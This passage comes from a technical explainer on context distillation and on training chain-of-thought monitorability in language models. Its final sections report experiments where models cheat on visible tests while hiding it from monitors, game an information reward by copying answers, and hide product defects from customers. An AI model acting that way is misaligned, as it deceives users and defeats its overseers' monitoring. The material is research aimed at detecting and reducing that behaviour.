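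Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared the two forms. The extra text was either a list of lessons from earlier problems or a system prompt written for the task. Neither student could see it during the test:

| Model and task | Without the text | With the text | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
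| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |

Both students did better than their teacher, so imitation doesn't always preserve a teacher's errors in practice. The direction of the KL divergence may be part of the reason. The on-policy method uses KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalizes the student for giving answers the teacher rarely gives, but not much for dropping some of the teacher's answers. With the dose probabilities above, a student that always answered 5 mg would have a divergence of only 0.36 nats, while KL(teacher ‖ student) would be infinite. But the off-policy students trained with KL(teacher ‖ student) and also beat the teacher, so there must be other causes.

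In these experiments, the same advice applied to every problem, so the student could store it in its weights. Erasure is different because the reasoning about a particular dose is new each time, and a model that has never seen the problem can't have stored that reasoning. After an erasure, the text the model keeps has to contain what it needs.

### Imitating the model that still has its history

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) applies imitation to text of this second kind. The model is an agent that searches documents or repairs software over many steps. When its context reaches 32,000 tokens, it writes a summary, and the program then deletes everything except the task, the summary and the latest step. The model ran with thinking mode off, so the deleted text is mainly a record of actions and their results.

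The model continues from the shortened context. Afterwards, the same network reads the continuation again with the full history in front of it, and the program measures the KL divergence at each token of the model's actions, up to the next summary. This is used in two ways:

- The summary gets a reward equal to minus the total divergence, so a summary that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged scores highest.
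- Each action token gets a score of ln(probability with the full history / probability with the summary). If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is −1.61.

The calculation treats the full-history predictions as constants, so the update can't lower the divergence directly by making the full-history behaviour worse. CERL avoids the same loophole.

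Jiang and colleagues add this to the usual reward for completing the task. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the combination scored 4.6 points higher than the task reward alone on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, and 4.3 points higher on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The agent also used fewer tool calls and tokens. The BrowseComp-Plus test here has only 150 questions, so 4.6 points is about seven questions. The advantage was larger with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which makes the agent summarize more often. All the figures are for imitation and task reward together, so they don't measure the effect of imitation alone.

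The effect was much larger in *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik et al., 2026). The agent in this experiment rewrites a short memory at every step and receives only the task, this memory and the newest observation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that receives the whole history. Training raises the probability of the agent's own action tokens, each with a weight that depends on the probability the teacher assigns it. A token gets a weight of 0.97 if the teacher's probability is twice the agent's, and 0.03 if it is half.

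They tested the agents on 128 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After 100 training steps, the share of tasks completed exactly was 24.2% with the task reward alone and 86.7% with the teacher as well for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 11.7% and 57.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Results went up and down during training, so the best checkpoints give a fairer comparison:

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
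|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history (the teacher) | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Task reward, short memory | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Task reward and teacher, short memory | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Task reward, full history | 81.3% | 82.8% |

The teacher was very poor at the task, partly because its history often exceeded the input limit, so the agents can't have succeeded by copying its overall behaviour. The teacher may have helped by keeping the agents using their memory. With only the task reward, they almost stopped using it, changing it on just 13% and 9% of turns, compared with 100% and 97% with the teacher. A reward at the end of an episode gives little information about which step went wrong, whereas the teacher provides a signal at every action. On a second set of tasks, in a computer terminal, the teacher improved results only modestly.

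### When the erased text comes back

A student trained to work without a text may do worse when the text is in its prompt again. Wang and colleagues found this in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tested. On medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 74.8% correctly without its system prompt and 65.3% with it. Context distillation trains the student only on prompts without the text, so it doesn't constrain the student's outputs when the text is present. The same effect may account for part of CERL's negative gap.

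Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On mathematics problems, a small Qwen3 model scored 61.7% without the extra text and 61.6% with it. Yet of the cases it got right without the text, it got 15.9% wrong with the text. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the experimenters sampled the answers at random. On the medical questions, the model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling could not change its answers, and the share was 15.7%.

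Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the text, treating the latter as fixed. This lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong when the text was added in 12 of the 14 combinations, by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. But matching two distributions can also make the better one worse. In one navigation game, a student won 86.5% of games with the extra text and 73.4% without it. After training with the penalty, it won 70.1% with the text and 74.5% without it, so the gap narrowed mostly because the text was no longer useful.

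### Making the reasoning more informative about the output

The methods so far try to keep a model's behaviour the same when text is removed. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the text and rewards I(A;R|Q), the amount of information the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the question already gives, to help monitors detect misbehaviour.

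They prove a bound similar to the one above. Let Y be a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;R|Q)). With 0.02 nats of information about cheating, that is at most 20 percentage points. Reasoning that contains no information about the output can't help at all. Reasoning that does contain such information may still not help, for example if it settles the names of a program's variables but doesn't reveal whether the program cheats.

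A real monitor also has to interpret the text. Anwar and colleagues define the information gap as the average KL divergence between the model's true output distribution and the one a monitor predicts from the same question and reasoning. A masked model adds the same kind of error to the completeness measure. The gap is zero if the model monitors itself, which matters most if the reasoning is in a private code.

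To estimate the reward, they use the group of attempts that GRPO already produces for each question:

reward for attempt i = ln p(Aᵢ | Q, Rᵢ) − ln [ average over k of p(Aᵢ | Q, Rₖ) ]

If the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning from the same attempt, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts, the average of the four is 0.3. The reward is then ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, before it is divided by the length of the output. If all four probabilities are 0.8, the reward is zero.

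The reward therefore has no effect on questions that always get the same answer. In the XOR example, the question determines the answer, so I(A;R|Q) is zero both for the model that copies its written result and for the one that ignores it. A model can also increase the reward by varying its answers more, as long as each answer matches its reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues tried it on three tasks that each had a built-in way to cheat. In the first, a program only had to pass two visible tests. In the second, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In the third, a formal version of a theorem only had to compile, whatever it stated. On the second and third tasks, training on the task reward alone made the monitor less accurate, even though nothing in the training penalized honest reasoning. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor reduced its accuracy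 further. With the information reward added as well, the model unlearned cheating on the first task, never began cheating on the second, and cheated less on the third.

They also tested whether a model would exploit the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions, in some runs with a prompt stating that predictable answers would score well. With that prompt, the share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. In the run with an ordinary prompt, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 91.4% for a model trained on the task reward, so the information reward may reduce accuracy.

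### Limiting how far the outputs can drift

The later paper *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes the information reward the main objective, with no task reward and no monitor. It caps the reward of the top quarter of attempts to give extra weight to the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the outputs may change, using the χ² divergence, which is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all outcomes. For the two paths in the dose example, the divergence is 0.01/0.2 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.15.

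The limit applies to p(A|Q,R), the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. The same reasoning must keep leading to much the same outputs, but the model can write different reasoning. If the limit applied only to p(A|Q), the outputs overall, the model could change what its words mean and develop a private code. A model that writes a sensible plan and then a program that cheats can improve in two ways. It can keep cheating and say so in its reasoning, which the paper calls revelation, or it can write reasoning that leads to an honest program, which the paper calls replacement.

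The researchers started with a model that had learned to cheat on visible tests and hide it from a monitor:

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

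Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised five times as many false alarms, and more than two thirds of the programs were neither cheating nor correct. Length is not the main explanation, because the reasoning in the last row was as long as in the second. The researchers also exchanged reasoning between the old and new models. As expected under replacement, most of the gain in correct programs came from the new model's reasoning, which the old model could also turn into correct code.

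In another test, the limit preserved some bad behaviour. A customer-support model had learned to hide product defects, and denied them in 55.6% of conversations involving a defect. Training with the limit reduced this to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Training without the limit ended the denials, and the model disclosed every defect. Keeping a model's outputs close to those of an earlier model preserves the earlier model's faults as well as its skills, as exact imitation would.

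The method also worked on models that had not been trained to hide anything. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the final response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter. Deleting copies of the answer from the reasoning hardly affected the gains in monitorability.

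It is less clear that the models came to depend more on their reasoning. In truncation tests, the reasoning had a greater influence on the output for the cheating and customer-support models, but not on the safety benchmarks. The researchers also measured how many reasoning chains on graduate-level science questions contained a passage that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. For a model that had learned to reason briefly, this share rose from 37.4% to between 40.9% and 41.9%, which is well within the margins of error.
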